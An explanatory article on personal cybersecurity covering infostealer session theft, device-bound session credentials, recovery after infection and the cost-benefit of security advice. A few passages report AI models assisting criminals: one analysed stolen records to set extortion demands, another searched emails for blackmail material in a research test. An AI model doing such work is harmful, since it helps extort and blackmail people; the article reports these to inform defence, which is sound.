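Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* examined a batch of logs that criminals gave away on August 2, 2026, to advertise their paid subscriptions. The batch covered 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. The table shows how many login tokens for four companies had not yet expired.

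| Company | Tokens found | Not yet expired |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 (94%) |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 (71%) |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 (29%) |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 (73%) |

An unexpired token may still fail, because the owner or the service may have ended the session. Okta, which sells protection against this kind of theft, counted expiry dates, not successful break-ins. But the differences suggest that services can do a lot to limit theft by shortening sessions.

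AI accounts are a fairly new target. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Warning* that infostealers have taken signed-in Claude sessions, which let criminals use up the victims' paid allowances. Okta also found 24 working API keys, which let programs use an AI service at the owner's expense. Owners can set a spending cap on such keys.

Stolen logins can also lead to attacks on employers. Verizon checked whether organisations hit by ransomware had suffered a credential leak beforehand. About 27% had no known leak that year. Of the rest, half had one within the 95 days before the criminals publicly named them as victims. The attack came before the naming, so the gap between leak and attack was shorter.

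This timing is weak evidence that the leaks caused the attacks, because leaks are common. Small organisations in Verizon's data had a median of seven a year. If leaks happened at random times, an organisation with two leaks a year would have a 45% chance of at least one in any 95-day period. With seven leaks a year, the chance would be 88%.

Verizon found brokers offering stolen access to companies, at around $700 for an ordinary account and around $1,300 for an administrator account. If an employee signs in to work from an infected home computer, their account could end up for sale too, so they should tell their employer about the infection immediately.

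### Device-bound sessions

Browsers can't reliably hide cookies from malware that has the same access to the computer as they do. Google tried encrypting them more strongly in 2024, but Okta notes that infostealer developers soon found ways around it. Device-bound sessions instead make a copied cookie useless on any other machine:

1. At login, the browser creates a pair of keys and keeps the private key in the computer's security chip, which doesn't let programs copy it.
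2. The site stores the public key and issues a cookie that lasts only a short time.
3. Before the cookie expires, the browser uses the private key to prove that it's still on the same computer, and the site issues a new cookie.
4. A thief who has copied the cookie can't renew it, so it soon stops working.

This resembles a passkey, but it identifies the computer instead of the person and keeps doing so after login. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) reports that Google has seen a "significant reduction" in session theft where it uses the system, but gives no figure.

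The protection has limits. W3C's draft specification, *Device Bound Session Credentials*, acknowledges that malware still running on the victim's computer can use the session there. Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* explains that Chrome can fall back to a long-lived cookie if a renewal fails. This avoids signing people out by accident, but it may leave a useful cookie for a thief to copy.

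Few people had much of this protection in late 2026, because both the browser and the website have to support it. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that it was generally available in Chrome on Windows, including for personal Google accounts. Chrome on Macs followed gradually. The login company Corbado found in October that Microsoft's Edge also supported it, that Apple had announced nothing for Safari, and that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, opposed the design. Chrome on phones did not support it.

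Websites have been slower to adopt device-bound sessions. Report URI, a security monitoring service run by Helme, began offering them to all its users on September 1, 2026. According to *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (2026), it was one of the first sites outside Google to do so. About 68% of its active sessions were bound to a device, but most of its users are developers and security professionals. The hosting company Vercel started a slow rollout in November, according to Zorz (2026) in *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews*.

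Users don't need to switch anything on. Someone who relies heavily on a Google account and uses a Windows PC or a Mac benefits from keeping Chrome up to date, but most other accounts gain nothing from this protection yet. In any browser, signing out of a bank or cryptocurrency exchange after each visit is a sensible habit, because a well-designed site then cancels the session, while closing the tab usually leaves it active.

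### When a service loses personal data

Some precautions limit what a thief can steal in a company's breach or do with the stolen data, but there is much less evidence for them than for second factors.

| Measure | Harm it limits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Storing less data | The amount a thief can copy | Expert judgement |
| Closing old accounts | The number of companies that can leak data | Expert judgement |
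| Breach alerts | The time a leaked password stays in use | Measured, with a modest effect |
| Credit freeze | Loans and cards opened in the victim's name | Lenders' normal procedure, plus expert judgement |
| Bank alerts | The time before the victim notices a theft | Expert judgement |
| Transfer limits | The amount a thief can take in a day | Expert judgement |

People can start storing less data by leaving optional fields blank and removing saved cards from shops they rarely use. An inbox often contains years of passport scans, tax returns and medical letters, and anyone who gets into it can download them within minutes. It's safer to move the ones worth keeping to an encrypted folder or a disconnected drive, and then delete them from the mailbox and its bin.

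Closing old accounts leaves fewer places for data to leak from. In the earlier illustration of 50 accounts, each with a 2% yearly chance of a leak, closing 20 would cut the expected number of leaks from 1 a year to 0.6. This assumes the companies delete the records. Some have to keep them for tax or legal reasons, and others just hide the profile. Where the law gives people a right to erasure, as in the EU and Britain, it's worth asking explicitly for deletion. Verizon lists disabling dormant accounts among its recommended controls for organisations, but does not measure how much it helps.

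Breach alerts tell people when their details turn up in a known leak. Many password managers provide them, and so does the free website Have I Been Pwned. They come too late to stop the leak and can't cover one that nobody has discovered. People also ignore most alerts, as Google's 2019 experiment showed. Criminals send fake breach notices, so it's safer not to follow links in any notice.

A credit freeze stops a criminal from borrowing in someone else's name. In the United States, lenders usually check an applicant's file at one of the three main credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion). A freeze stops the bureau from showing the file to new lenders, and most lenders refuse an application they can't check. Freezes are free, don't affect the credit score and last until the person lifts them. However, people have to request one from each bureau and lift it temporarily when they want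 a loan.

Freezing credit before any breach makes sense because a Social Security number stays useful to criminals for decades. A freeze doesn't protect existing bank accounts or cards, or stop someone from filing a false tax return. Other countries have different systems. In Britain, for example, people can pay the fraud prevention service Cifas to add a warning to their name, which prompts Cifas members to make extra checks.

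Bank alerts work best when they cover every payment and every new payee, because thieves often test a card with a small purchase. Alerts sent by text or through the bank's app are safer than email alerts, which someone who has broken into the owner's email can delete before the owner sees them. How quickly the owner reports a theft can also affect how much the bank has to refund.

Transfer limits cap the loss even if the owner misses the alert. Suppose a thief gets into an account holding $20,000 and the owner notices after two days. With a daily limit of $1,000, the thief can take at most $2,000. The limit doesn't help if the thief can raise it from the same app, so it works best when an increase takes effect only after a day or needs a call from the bank.

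### Backups and the disconnected copy

A backup protects against ransomware, theft, fire and a dropped laptop. Ransomware encrypts every file it can change, including files on any drive plugged in at the time. If a folder syncs to the cloud, the sync program may replace the good cloud copies with encrypted ones. Some cloud services keep old versions for a while, but an intruder with the password or a session cookie may be able to delete them.

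At least one copy should therefore be on a drive that is connected only while files are being copied. Scribner's December guide gives the same advice, and Verizon recommends that organisations keep an isolated copy of their recovery data. Both recommendations are expert judgement, but the reasoning is hard to fault because malware can't change files on a disconnected drive.

A fire could destroy a backup drive kept at home, so the best arrangement is an automatic cloud backup plus the disconnected drive. Someone who backs up to the drive every Sunday would lose at most a week of work if they had to restore from it. Restoring a few files once or twice a year is also worthwhile, because people often discover that a backup is incomplete only when they need it.

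Verizon found that 69% of ransomware victims refused to pay in 2025, up from 65% the year before. Better backups may be one reason, but the figures don't isolate their effect, and they cover organisations rather than individuals. Many ransomware groups also copy files before encrypting them and threaten to publish the copies. Backups can't prevent this, which is another reason to keep fewer sensitive documents on the computer.

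### What to do after an infection

The order of the steps below matters because each one stops the attacker from undoing the next. BugsToday advises people to end active sessions and change credentials from a clean device. The full sequence is based on expert judgement about how these attacks work rather than on trials.

1. Use a clean device. The owner should disconnect the infected computer from the internet and leave it alone. An up-to-date phone is usually a good substitute. Someone who changes passwords on the infected computer may give the attacker all the new ones.
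2. Secure the email account. This means changing the password, signing out all other devices and deleting any unfamiliar forwarding rule. Someone who starts with a shop or social network can lose the account again within minutes, because an intruder in the mailbox can request another password reset.
3. End all sessions on the other important accounts, including the password manager and the account that syncs passkeys. The option is usually called something like "sign out everywhere". If the owner only changes passwords, some services leave the thief signed in.
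4. Replace the credentials. If the owner stops after ending the sessions, a thief with the saved password may simply log in again. Every password saved in the browser needs replacing, and so does everything in a password manager that was unlocked during the infection. API keys and permissions for connected apps need cancelling too. After changing a password, it's worth ending all sessions once more in case the thief got back in between the two steps.
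5. Check the recovery settings and forwarding rules on every account, including the mailbox again. Intruders may add their own phone number, backup email or passkey. An owner who skips this can do everything else correctly and still lose the account a month later.
6. Contact the bank. It can replace cards, watch for unusual payments and block transfers. Calling first can mean a long wait on hold while the intruder is still reading the owner's email, and any new online banking password might go straight to the thief.

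However, anyone who sees a payment they didn't make should first call the bank, immediately and from a phone that hasn't been compromised, and ideally have someone else start securing the email account. People who sent money to a scammer should also call the bank first, since it can sometimes recall a recent payment.

The last step is to clean the infected computer. Antivirus software may miss part of the infection, so it's safest to erase the computer completely and reinstall the operating system. The owner can then restore documents from the backup, but should download programs again from their makers. Signing in to accounts on the computer before the reinstallation could compromise those accounts again.

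### One infection, from download to recovery

The Hacker News (2025) describes research by Flare on more than 20 million logs. Infostealers typically took the data in less than an hour, and criminals often hijacked company sessions within 24 hours. The following case is invented but matches those times. The owner uses Firefox on a Windows laptop and signs in to a Google account with a passkey.

| Time | What happens |
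|---|---|
| Saturday, 20:00 | The owner downloads a cracked video editor, turns off the antivirus as instructed and runs it |
| 20:15 | The malware has sent the saved passwords and session cookies to a criminal's server |
| Sunday, 08:30 | A buyer loads the Google cookie into another browser, opens the mailbox without a passkey and sets up a forwarding rule |
| 08:50 | The buyer requests a password reset at a shop that has the owner's card |
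| 09:00 | The owner sees the reset email on their phone, realises what has happened and disconnects the laptop |
| 09:05 | Using the phone, the owner changes the Google password, signs out all other devices and deletes the forwarding rule |
| 09:20 | The owner ends the sessions at the bank, the shop and the password manager |
| 09:40 | The owner starts replacing passwords, which takes until 11:00 |
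| 11:00 | The owner finds and removes an unfamiliar phone number in the shop account's recovery settings |
| 11:15 | The owner calls the bank, which replaces the card |
| 14:00 | The owner erases the laptop, reinstalls Windows and restores documents from a disconnected drive |
| Monday, 09:00 | The owner freezes their credit, because the mailbox contained old tax returns |

The buyer had 35 minutes in the mailbox. If the owner had first spent 40 minutes on hold with the bank, the buyer would have had 75 minutes and could have reset several more accounts. If the owner had changed the Google password on the laptop on Saturday night without removing the malware, the thief could have captured the new password too.

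A device-bound session would probably have prevented the Sunday break-in, because the cookie copied on Saturday evening would have expired long before 08:30. The owner would still have needed to replace the saved passwords. Nothing the owner did on Sunday could retrieve the tax returns if the buyer had already downloaded them. Moving them out of the mailbox years earlier would have kept them from the buyer, unless they were also on the laptop.

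## Deciding which precautions are worth the effort

Someone who replaces 80 passwords, clears out an old mailbox, freezes their credit and inspects every link will spend days on security, and most of the harm they guard against would never have happened to them. A precaution is worth taking only if the harm it prevents outweighs the time it takes. A few are clearly worth it, mostly ones that people set up once and then forget. AI makes these more valuable because it makes ordinary people easier to attack, but it has also made some older advice nearly worthless.

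### The argument for ignoring security advice

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who ignore security advice are behaving rationally, though experts often call them lazy. He pointed out that everyone who follows a piece of advice spends time on it year after year, while only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. The advice does more good than harm only if the time it takes is worth less than the reduction in the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage the attack would do.

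Most of the advice that Herley examined failed this test. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year, and Herley assumed that each victim spent 10 hours sorting out the consequences. That averages about 2.2 minutes a year per user. Checking web addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, so the advice would waste 164 times as much time as phishing did, even if it stopped every attack. Phishing losses came to about 33 cents a year for each American adult online.

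Herley recommended that experts measure how often each attack succeeds, withdraw advice that no longer helps and rank the rest. Without a ranking, people have to guess which items on a long list matter. The paper includes a note that Herley wasn't telling people to ignore all advice.

Herley's argument is weaker now, partly because it assumed that banks would refund nearly all stolen money, since American rules limit a customer's liability for unauthorised transfers to $50 if they report the loss within two days. Those rules generally don't help people whom a criminal has persuaded to send the money themselves, or people who lose cryptocurrency.

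Herley also thought that using a different password on every site reduced risk only slightly, while giving people almost four times as many passwords to remember. His estimate covered passwords stolen by phishing or by a dishonest employee, but not the leaks of whole databases that attackers now use for credential stuffing. Password managers have also since removed most of the work of remembering passwords.

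### How to work out what a precaution is worth

A precaution's yearly value is the chance of a loss that year, times the size of the loss, times the share of such losses the precaution prevents. Dividing this by the value of an hour of someone's time gives the most hours they should spend on the precaution each year. The figures below are illustrative and value time at $30 an hour.

| Yearly chance of a $1,000 loss | Share prevented | Value per year | Time it justifies |
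|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Half | $10 | 20 minutes |
| 6% | Half | $30 | 1 hour |
| 6% | One-tenth | $6 | 12 minutes |

If AI triples the risk, a precaution that works as well as before justifies three times as much effort. The last row shows what happens if AI also makes the precaution less effective. Checking emails for spelling mistakes is an example, because the risk of phishing may have grown while the mistakes have mostly disappeared.

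Each precaution also leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Suppose somebody with a 6% yearly risk of losing $1,000 takes three precautions, each of which halves the remaining risk. The first is worth $30 a year, the second $15 and the third $7.50. It therefore makes sense to start with the most effective precautions, and someone who has already taken those few can reasonably skip the rest.

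Precautions that take effort only once are much more worthwhile by this calculation than daily habits. An hour of setup that lasts three years averages 20 minutes a year. Passkeys may even save time. In the FIDO Alliance's figures, signing in with a passkey was about 23 seconds faster than with other methods. Over 200 sign-ins a year, that would save roughly 75 minutes, which is a benefit even to someone who is never attacked.

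Losses reported to the FBI in 2025 from account takeover, phishing and identity theft came to about $2.80 for each of roughly 270 million American adults, which would justify less than six minutes of effort a year. If only a tenth of these losses were reported, the full amount would justify nearly an hour. Reported losses from all internet crime were about $77 per adult, mostly from fraud in which the victims sent the money.

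These averages include losses by businesses, which makes them too high for individuals. But they leave out the time victims spend recovering and the loss of things money can't replace, such as family photos. An average also treats a small chance of losing $50,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of a few dollars. People who couldn't recover from the large loss have good reason to spend more on avoiding it, just as they buy fire insurance that on average costs more than it pays out.

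### Why many careless people are never attacked

Many people reuse passwords and ignore updates for years without obvious harm, which suggests that attackers don't always find the weakest point. Florêncio and Herley (2013), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, explain this by attackers' finances. A criminal who attacks a whole population has to make a profit on average, and many attacks that would work against one person lose money when tried on a million. For example, knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally unlock a bank account, but learning a million dogs' names costs more than the accounts would bring in.

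*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) divides attacks by how their costs grow with the number of victims. Sending the same phishing email to twice as many people costs hardly any more, so such attacks can reach everybody. Researching each victim costs about the same, so the attacker has to choose victims carefully. Attacks that need physical proximity are even harder to repeat, because getting close to a million people costs far more than getting close to one.

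Criminals have trouble choosing victims because they can't see in advance who will fall for an attack and have money to steal. Suppose only one person in 10,000 is a profitable target, and the criminal needs one attack in 20 to succeed. Herley calculates that the criminal must then find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. Few traits are that revealing, so most people who could have been robbed are left alone.

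The criminal also has to turn access into money. Banks can reverse many fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in an irreversible form. A mule is useful only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce. Herley argues that the shortage of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does.

### Whether AI removes this protection

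AI reduces the cost of researching each victim. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini et al., 2025) argues that this will make it profitable to tailor attacks to individuals. A model could search for easy flaws in thousands of less popular programs instead of one difficult flaw in a popular one. It could also read each victim's files and decide what to threaten them with. In one test, a model searched the published emails of the energy company Enron without human help and found evidence of an executive's affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. The paper acknowledges that some of the attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but expects falling prices to change that.

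In Herley's calculation, if a successful attack brings in $200, a criminal who spends $10 per attempt needs one success in 20 to break even, while one who spends 10 cents needs only one in 2,000. If one person in 10,000 is a profitable target, the criminal needs a trait that helps identify them. At $10 per attempt, that trait must be 500 times as common among profitable targets as in the whole population, but at 10 cents, five times is enough. These prices are illustrative, but the personalised emails in the 2026 university experiment cost only about three cents each.

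Events in 2025 and 2026 partly support the prediction. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude Code tool to extort at least 17 organisations, and that the model had analysed stolen financial records to suggest how much to demand. A year later, one person's agents broke into 395 organisations in an attack on a print-management program, which fits the prediction that attackers would turn to less popular software.

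However, the victims in both cases were organisations, which have more money than most people and more reason to pay. In April, Dash (2026) predicted in *Y2K 2.0* that individuals would soon face attacks designed for their own combination of software and habits, but offered no data. Public evidence of AI-built exploits tailored to ordinary people is still scarce. Blackmail victims may keep quiet, though, and people who lose money rarely know whether attackers used AI to choose them.

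The large increase in published flaws hasn't led to a similar increase in known attacks. *Personal protection and open source maintenance as AI speeds up vulnerability discovery* (2026), an article from the anoni.net community, cites an analysis by the security firm Brandefense, which found that CISA had added roughly three flaws to its list of exploited ones for every thousand published in 2026. Finding more flaws doesn't remove every obstacle to profiting from them.

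Unremarkable targets still have some protection against exploits, but much less against deception, because a criminal can now write a personal message to almost anyone with little effort and see who answers. Collecting the money is still difficult when a bank can delay or reverse the payment, but much easier when the victim sends cryptocurrency.

### Whether careful people are compromised less often

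If precautions work, careful people should have fewer infected devices and hijacked accounts. Few studies have checked this directly, and their results are surprisingly unclear.

For *Measuring Security Practices and How They Impact Security* (2019), DeKoven and colleagues monitored the network traffic of about 15,000 computers at a university for six months. They inferred from the traffic what software each computer ran and whether it had been updated, and looked for clear signs that the computer was compromised. Computers used for peer-to-peer file sharing, for example, were more likely to be compromised.

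It's hard to tell from this whether file sharing caused the infections. People who share files may also download more cracked software or spend more time online, which gives attackers more opportunities. Useful precautions can even look harmful, because some people install security software only after an infection. Network monitoring can also miss malware that generates little traffic, and students' laptops may not resemble ordinary household computers.

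*Do or Do Not, There Is No Try* (Forget, Pearman, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) compared what people said about security with data from their home computers. People who were more involved in maintaining their computers didn't necessarily have more secure ones. Some put effort into the wrong things, while others did little and left the automatic settings alone. This was a small interview study, so it can't measure how much any precaution reduces risk. The most involved people may also have used their computers more heavily or become interested because of earlier problems.

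These studies are stronger evidence against the value of general diligence than against particular precautions. The evidence for using a second factor, for instance, comes from measured attacks and from what happened after Google enrolled people automatically. It doesn't depend on whether careful people have fewer security problems overall. But the studies do suggest that being interested in security protects people less than having a few settings right.

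### Too much advice

*Security Fatigue* (Stanton, Theofanos, Prettyman and colleagues, 2016) draws on interviews with 40 people about their online lives. More than half brought up weariness, though the interviewers hadn't planned to ask about it. They were tired of remembering passwords and of being told to stay alert, and some had concluded that nothing they did would make a difference. Interviews with 40 people can't show how common this fatigue is in the population or how many accounts are compromised because of it. Fatigue differs from habituation because a tired person may notice the advice and still decide not to follow it.

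The amount of security advice makes it hard to choose which to follow. Redmiles, Warford, Jayanti and colleagues (2020) collected 1,264 documents for *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web* and found 374 different recommendations in them. Experts and ordinary users thought most of the recommendations were reasonably clear and possible to follow, but between them the experts placed 118 different recommendations among the top five things people should do.

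Experts don't follow all of this advice either. In *Replication*, Ortloff, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated a survey first published in 2015, this time with 75 security experts and 990 other people in the United States. The table shows what each group reported doing.

| Practice | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Use a second factor on at least one account | 99% | 93% |
| Use an authenticator app | 95% | 58% |
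| Use passkeys | 39% | 39% |
| Use a password manager for every account | 52% | 25% |
| Don't use a password manager | 9% | 44% |
| Use antivirus software | 33% | 73% |
| Never open attachments from unknown senders | 11% | 56% |

Eighty percent of the experts rated the rule in the last row as good advice for other people. Those who don't follow it themselves may know which attachments are safe to open, or may have found that nobody can do a normal job while obeying it. Experts tended to prefer advice to do something, such as installing updates, while non-experts preferred advice to avoid something, such as opening an unexpected email. Herley's calculation supports the experts' preference, since an update can install itself but avoiding suspicious emails takes attention every day.

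Experts and non-experts disagreed most about password managers. When asked for the three most important things they do to stay safe, 59% of experts and 5% of non-experts mentioned one. Ortloff and colleagues measured opinions and reported habits rather than break-ins, so this doesn't prove that the non-experts are wrong. Most of the experts were European and recruited through personal contacts. People also tend to overstate their good habits, and those who take paid online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than the average adult.

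### Three recent lists compared

Some experts have tried to shorten the list. In November 2025, more than 80 security professionals signed *An Open Letter* (2025) against "hacklore", their name for catchy but inaccurate security advice. They asked people to stop repeating six old tips: avoid public Wi-Fi, never scan QR codes, never charge a phone from a public USB port, turn off Bluetooth, clear cookies regularly and change passwords regularly. In their place, the letter recommends updates, a second factor or passkey, strong passphrases and a password manager.

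EFF published its own advice, Quintin and McKinney's *Computer Security Is About to Get a Lot Worse* (2026), on October 23, two days after the PHP2Shell patches came out. According to the anoni.net article, EFF recommends updates, a different password for each site, a password manager and caution about phishing. EFF also suggests considering a browser extension that blocks trackers. Scribner published a third list for Axios in December, after the encryption warning, and sorted it into things to do today, tomorrow and later.

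| Advice | Who gives it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Install updates | All three | Strong, because attackers keep using flaws that already have patches |
| Use unique passwords, preferably in a manager | All three | Strong for unique passwords, weaker on whether a manager gets people to use them |
| Add a second factor or passkey | The letter and Axios, and EFF in its general guides | Strong |
| Watch for phishing | EFF, and Axios for phone calls | Weak for spotting fakes |
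| Back up files | Axios but not the letter | Expert judgement |
| Agree on a family code word | Axios but not the letter | No trials |
| Pay for identity monitoring | Axios, as an option | None given |

All three lists agree on updates and passwords, even though the letter predates the surge in AI-discovered flaws and the other two were written in response to it. The agreement isn't entirely independent, because executives from two password manager companies signed the letter, as did the head of the FIDO Alliance, which promotes passkeys. The executives would presumably recommend password managers anyway, but the signers' recommendations are still sound.

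Most of the advice that the letter rejects still doesn't seem worth following now that attackers use AI. A model might make a Bluetooth exploit easier to build, but a criminal still has to get near each victim to use it, so it can't be used on a million people at once. The letter gives no sources for its claims that such attacks are rare, and it applies only to people who aren't at high risk. Low Entropy's *The Hacklore Letter and Privacy* agrees with dropping four of the six tips, but warns that rejecting some of the old advice completely may reduce people's privacy.

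Part of the letter's password advice could mislead people. It says a strong password should be randomly generated, then suggests a short sentence of four or five words as an easy way to make it long enough. A sentence somebody makes up isn't random, so it is easier to guess than words picked by dice.

The paid services on Scribner's list are hard to justify for most people. Identity monitoring costs about $10 to $20 a month, or $120 to $240 a year. For example, if someone had a 2% chance of losing $1,000 in a year, preventing that loss completely would be worth only $20 a year, and Scribner acknowledges that the services don't offer complete protection. Americans can freeze their credit for free.

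### Who should do the work

Some experts think that even a short list of precautions is too much to expect of the public. The hacklore letter argues that software makers should fix their defective code instead of expecting more than a billion users to change their behaviour. The Hacklore Newsletter, from the same campaign, says that blaming breaches on human error "lets vendors off the hook". Many of the experts Ortloff and colleagues interviewed also wanted devices to be secure by default. One of them said that links are made to be clicked, so browsers and email programs should make clicking safe.

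The value of people's time supports this view. Herley valued one hour from every American internet user at a total of $2.6 billion, so saving each of them one minute was worth about $43 million. A company that spends $10 million on a safer default can easily save users more than that in time, but it doesn't collect those savings, so it may spend too little without outside pressure.

The EU is applying such pressure through the Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024. The law covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or network. It requires makers to sell products with secure default settings and to fix flaws for at least five years in most cases. Under its original timetable, the duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting begins in September 2026, and most other duties begin in December 2027. Serious violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5%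 of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A separate EU directive on product liability treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for certain harms that defective software causes. It applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. It covers some destroyed personal data but generally not purely financial losses, so someone who loses their savings because of a flaw in their phone may still need to rely on their bank or on national law.

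The opposing argument is that users can't wait for any of this to take effect. Most of the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements won't apply to products sold before December 2027 unless the maker substantially changes the product, so an old router may stay in use for years with flaws that nobody has to fix. Dash expects that millions of apps and devices will never get updates. Attackers also move quickly, and they will keep exploiting flaws while courts decide who is liable.

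Liability also works poorly for software that volunteers give away. The PHP Foundation called its delayed repair of the PHP2Shell flaws "a structural failure", caused partly by a lack of resources. Threatening volunteers with fines might only persuade them to stop contributing. In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, Quintin (2026) argues that companies that depend on such software should pay for its upkeep. According to the anoni.net article, though, EFF doesn't propose an amount or a way to collect it.

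Central repairs can work very well when somebody does the maintenance. Certbot, a free program that manages websites' encryption certificates, protects nearly 50 million domains. In *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites*, Portnoy and Warren (2026) describe preparing it for the changes prompted by December's encryption warning. Visitors to those websites will benefit without knowing Certbot exists.

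Automation also has a drawback, which Ortloff and colleagues note: people who feel they have lost control of their devices may look for ways around the automatic settings. A good default therefore comes with an explanation of what it does and lets people change it, while protecting the majority who never open the settings.

Product rules also can't stop criminals from talking people into sending money, which is how people lose the most. Rules for banks can help. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people tricked into sending money by domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. This gives both banks a reason to question unusual payments, but the refund rule doesn't cover cryptocurrency or most payments abroad.

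The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Vendors and services can prevent far more harm than their customers can, and they should have to pay when they fail to. But if a law takes effect next year, someone who reuses their email password today won't be protected by it until then, and changing the password takes a few minutes.

### What to do with one hour

The plan below is for an ordinary person and starts with the precautions that give the most benefit for the least effort. It takes an hour, which costs $30 if that person's time is worth $30 an hour. If the plan halves a 2% yearly risk of losing $1,000, it pays for itself in three years. If it halves a 6% risk, it pays for itself in one year. The times are estimates, and someone who runs out of time can stop after any row and keep the benefit of the earlier ones.

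| Minutes | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Turn on automatic updates on the phone and computer, install any that are waiting and restart the browser | It closes known flaws and needs almost no attention afterwards |
| 15 | Add a passkey to the main email account, check its recovery settings and put the backup codes on paper | Whoever controls the email account can reset most other passwords |
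| 5 | Protect the account that syncs the passkeys, and replace a short phone PIN with a longer passcode | A thief who opens this account may get everything stored in it |
| 10 | Add the bank's best second factor, turn on alerts for every payment and lower the transfer limit | These limit a theft even if something else fails |
| 15 | Turn on the built-in password manager and replace the reused passwords that matter most | A leak at one site then can't open the important accounts |
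| 5 | Start an automatic backup | It can finish by itself |
| 5 | Agree with the household to call back before sending money, and never to run cracked software or pasted commands | No software can reliably prevent these mistakes |

People who use one account for both email and passkeys save a few minutes, which they can spend on more passwords. A separate password manager takes longer to set up than a built-in one and can wait for another day. Buying a backup drive, freezing credit and replacing an unsupported router can also wait, though replacing the router should happen soon.

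This plan isn't enough for someone an attacker has a particular reason to target. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that attacks requiring effort for each victim are profitable only if a few people have far more to steal than everyone else and the attacker can tell who they are. Someone who discusses a large cryptocurrency holding online fits that description. Journalists, activists and politicians may be targeted even if attacking them isn't profitable, because a government that wants their messages doesn't need to make money. The Hacklore Newsletter criticises advice that doesn't distinguish such people from everyday users, because that advice burdens the public with precautions against attacks that few of them will face.

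A likely target who already has two hardware keys could spend the hour like this:

| Minutes | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Install every update by hand, then turn on Lockdown Mode or Android's Advanced Protection | Spyware may use a flaw before a patch exists |
| 20 | Register both keys with the main email account and the account that syncs the phone, and turn on the strictest login protection | A determined attacker will try the weaker sign-in methods |
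| 10 | Remove text messages as a recovery method and ask the phone company to block number transfers | A SIM swap is worth the effort against a valuable target |
| 5 | Sign out unfamiliar devices and remove connected apps that are no longer needed | Someone may already have access |
| 10 | Move the most sensitive files out of the mailbox, and any cryptocurrency seed phrase onto paper | An intruder can't copy what isn't there |
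| 5 | Agree with close colleagues and family on how to confirm unusual requests | Attackers may go through people the target trusts |

Using hardware keys for two accounts is enough to start with. *LLM-tier personal computer security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, advises against using hardware keys for large numbers of accounts because keeping spare keys registered with every account is so much work. Passkeys in a password manager are a sensible choice for the rest.

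An hour of preparation can't protect anyone from a government with commercial spyware. People who face that kind of attacker should get help from a specialist who can examine their devices and knows the threats in their country. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, runs a free helpline for journalists, activists and civil society groups. Anyone who suspects their phone is infected should contact the helpline from a different device.
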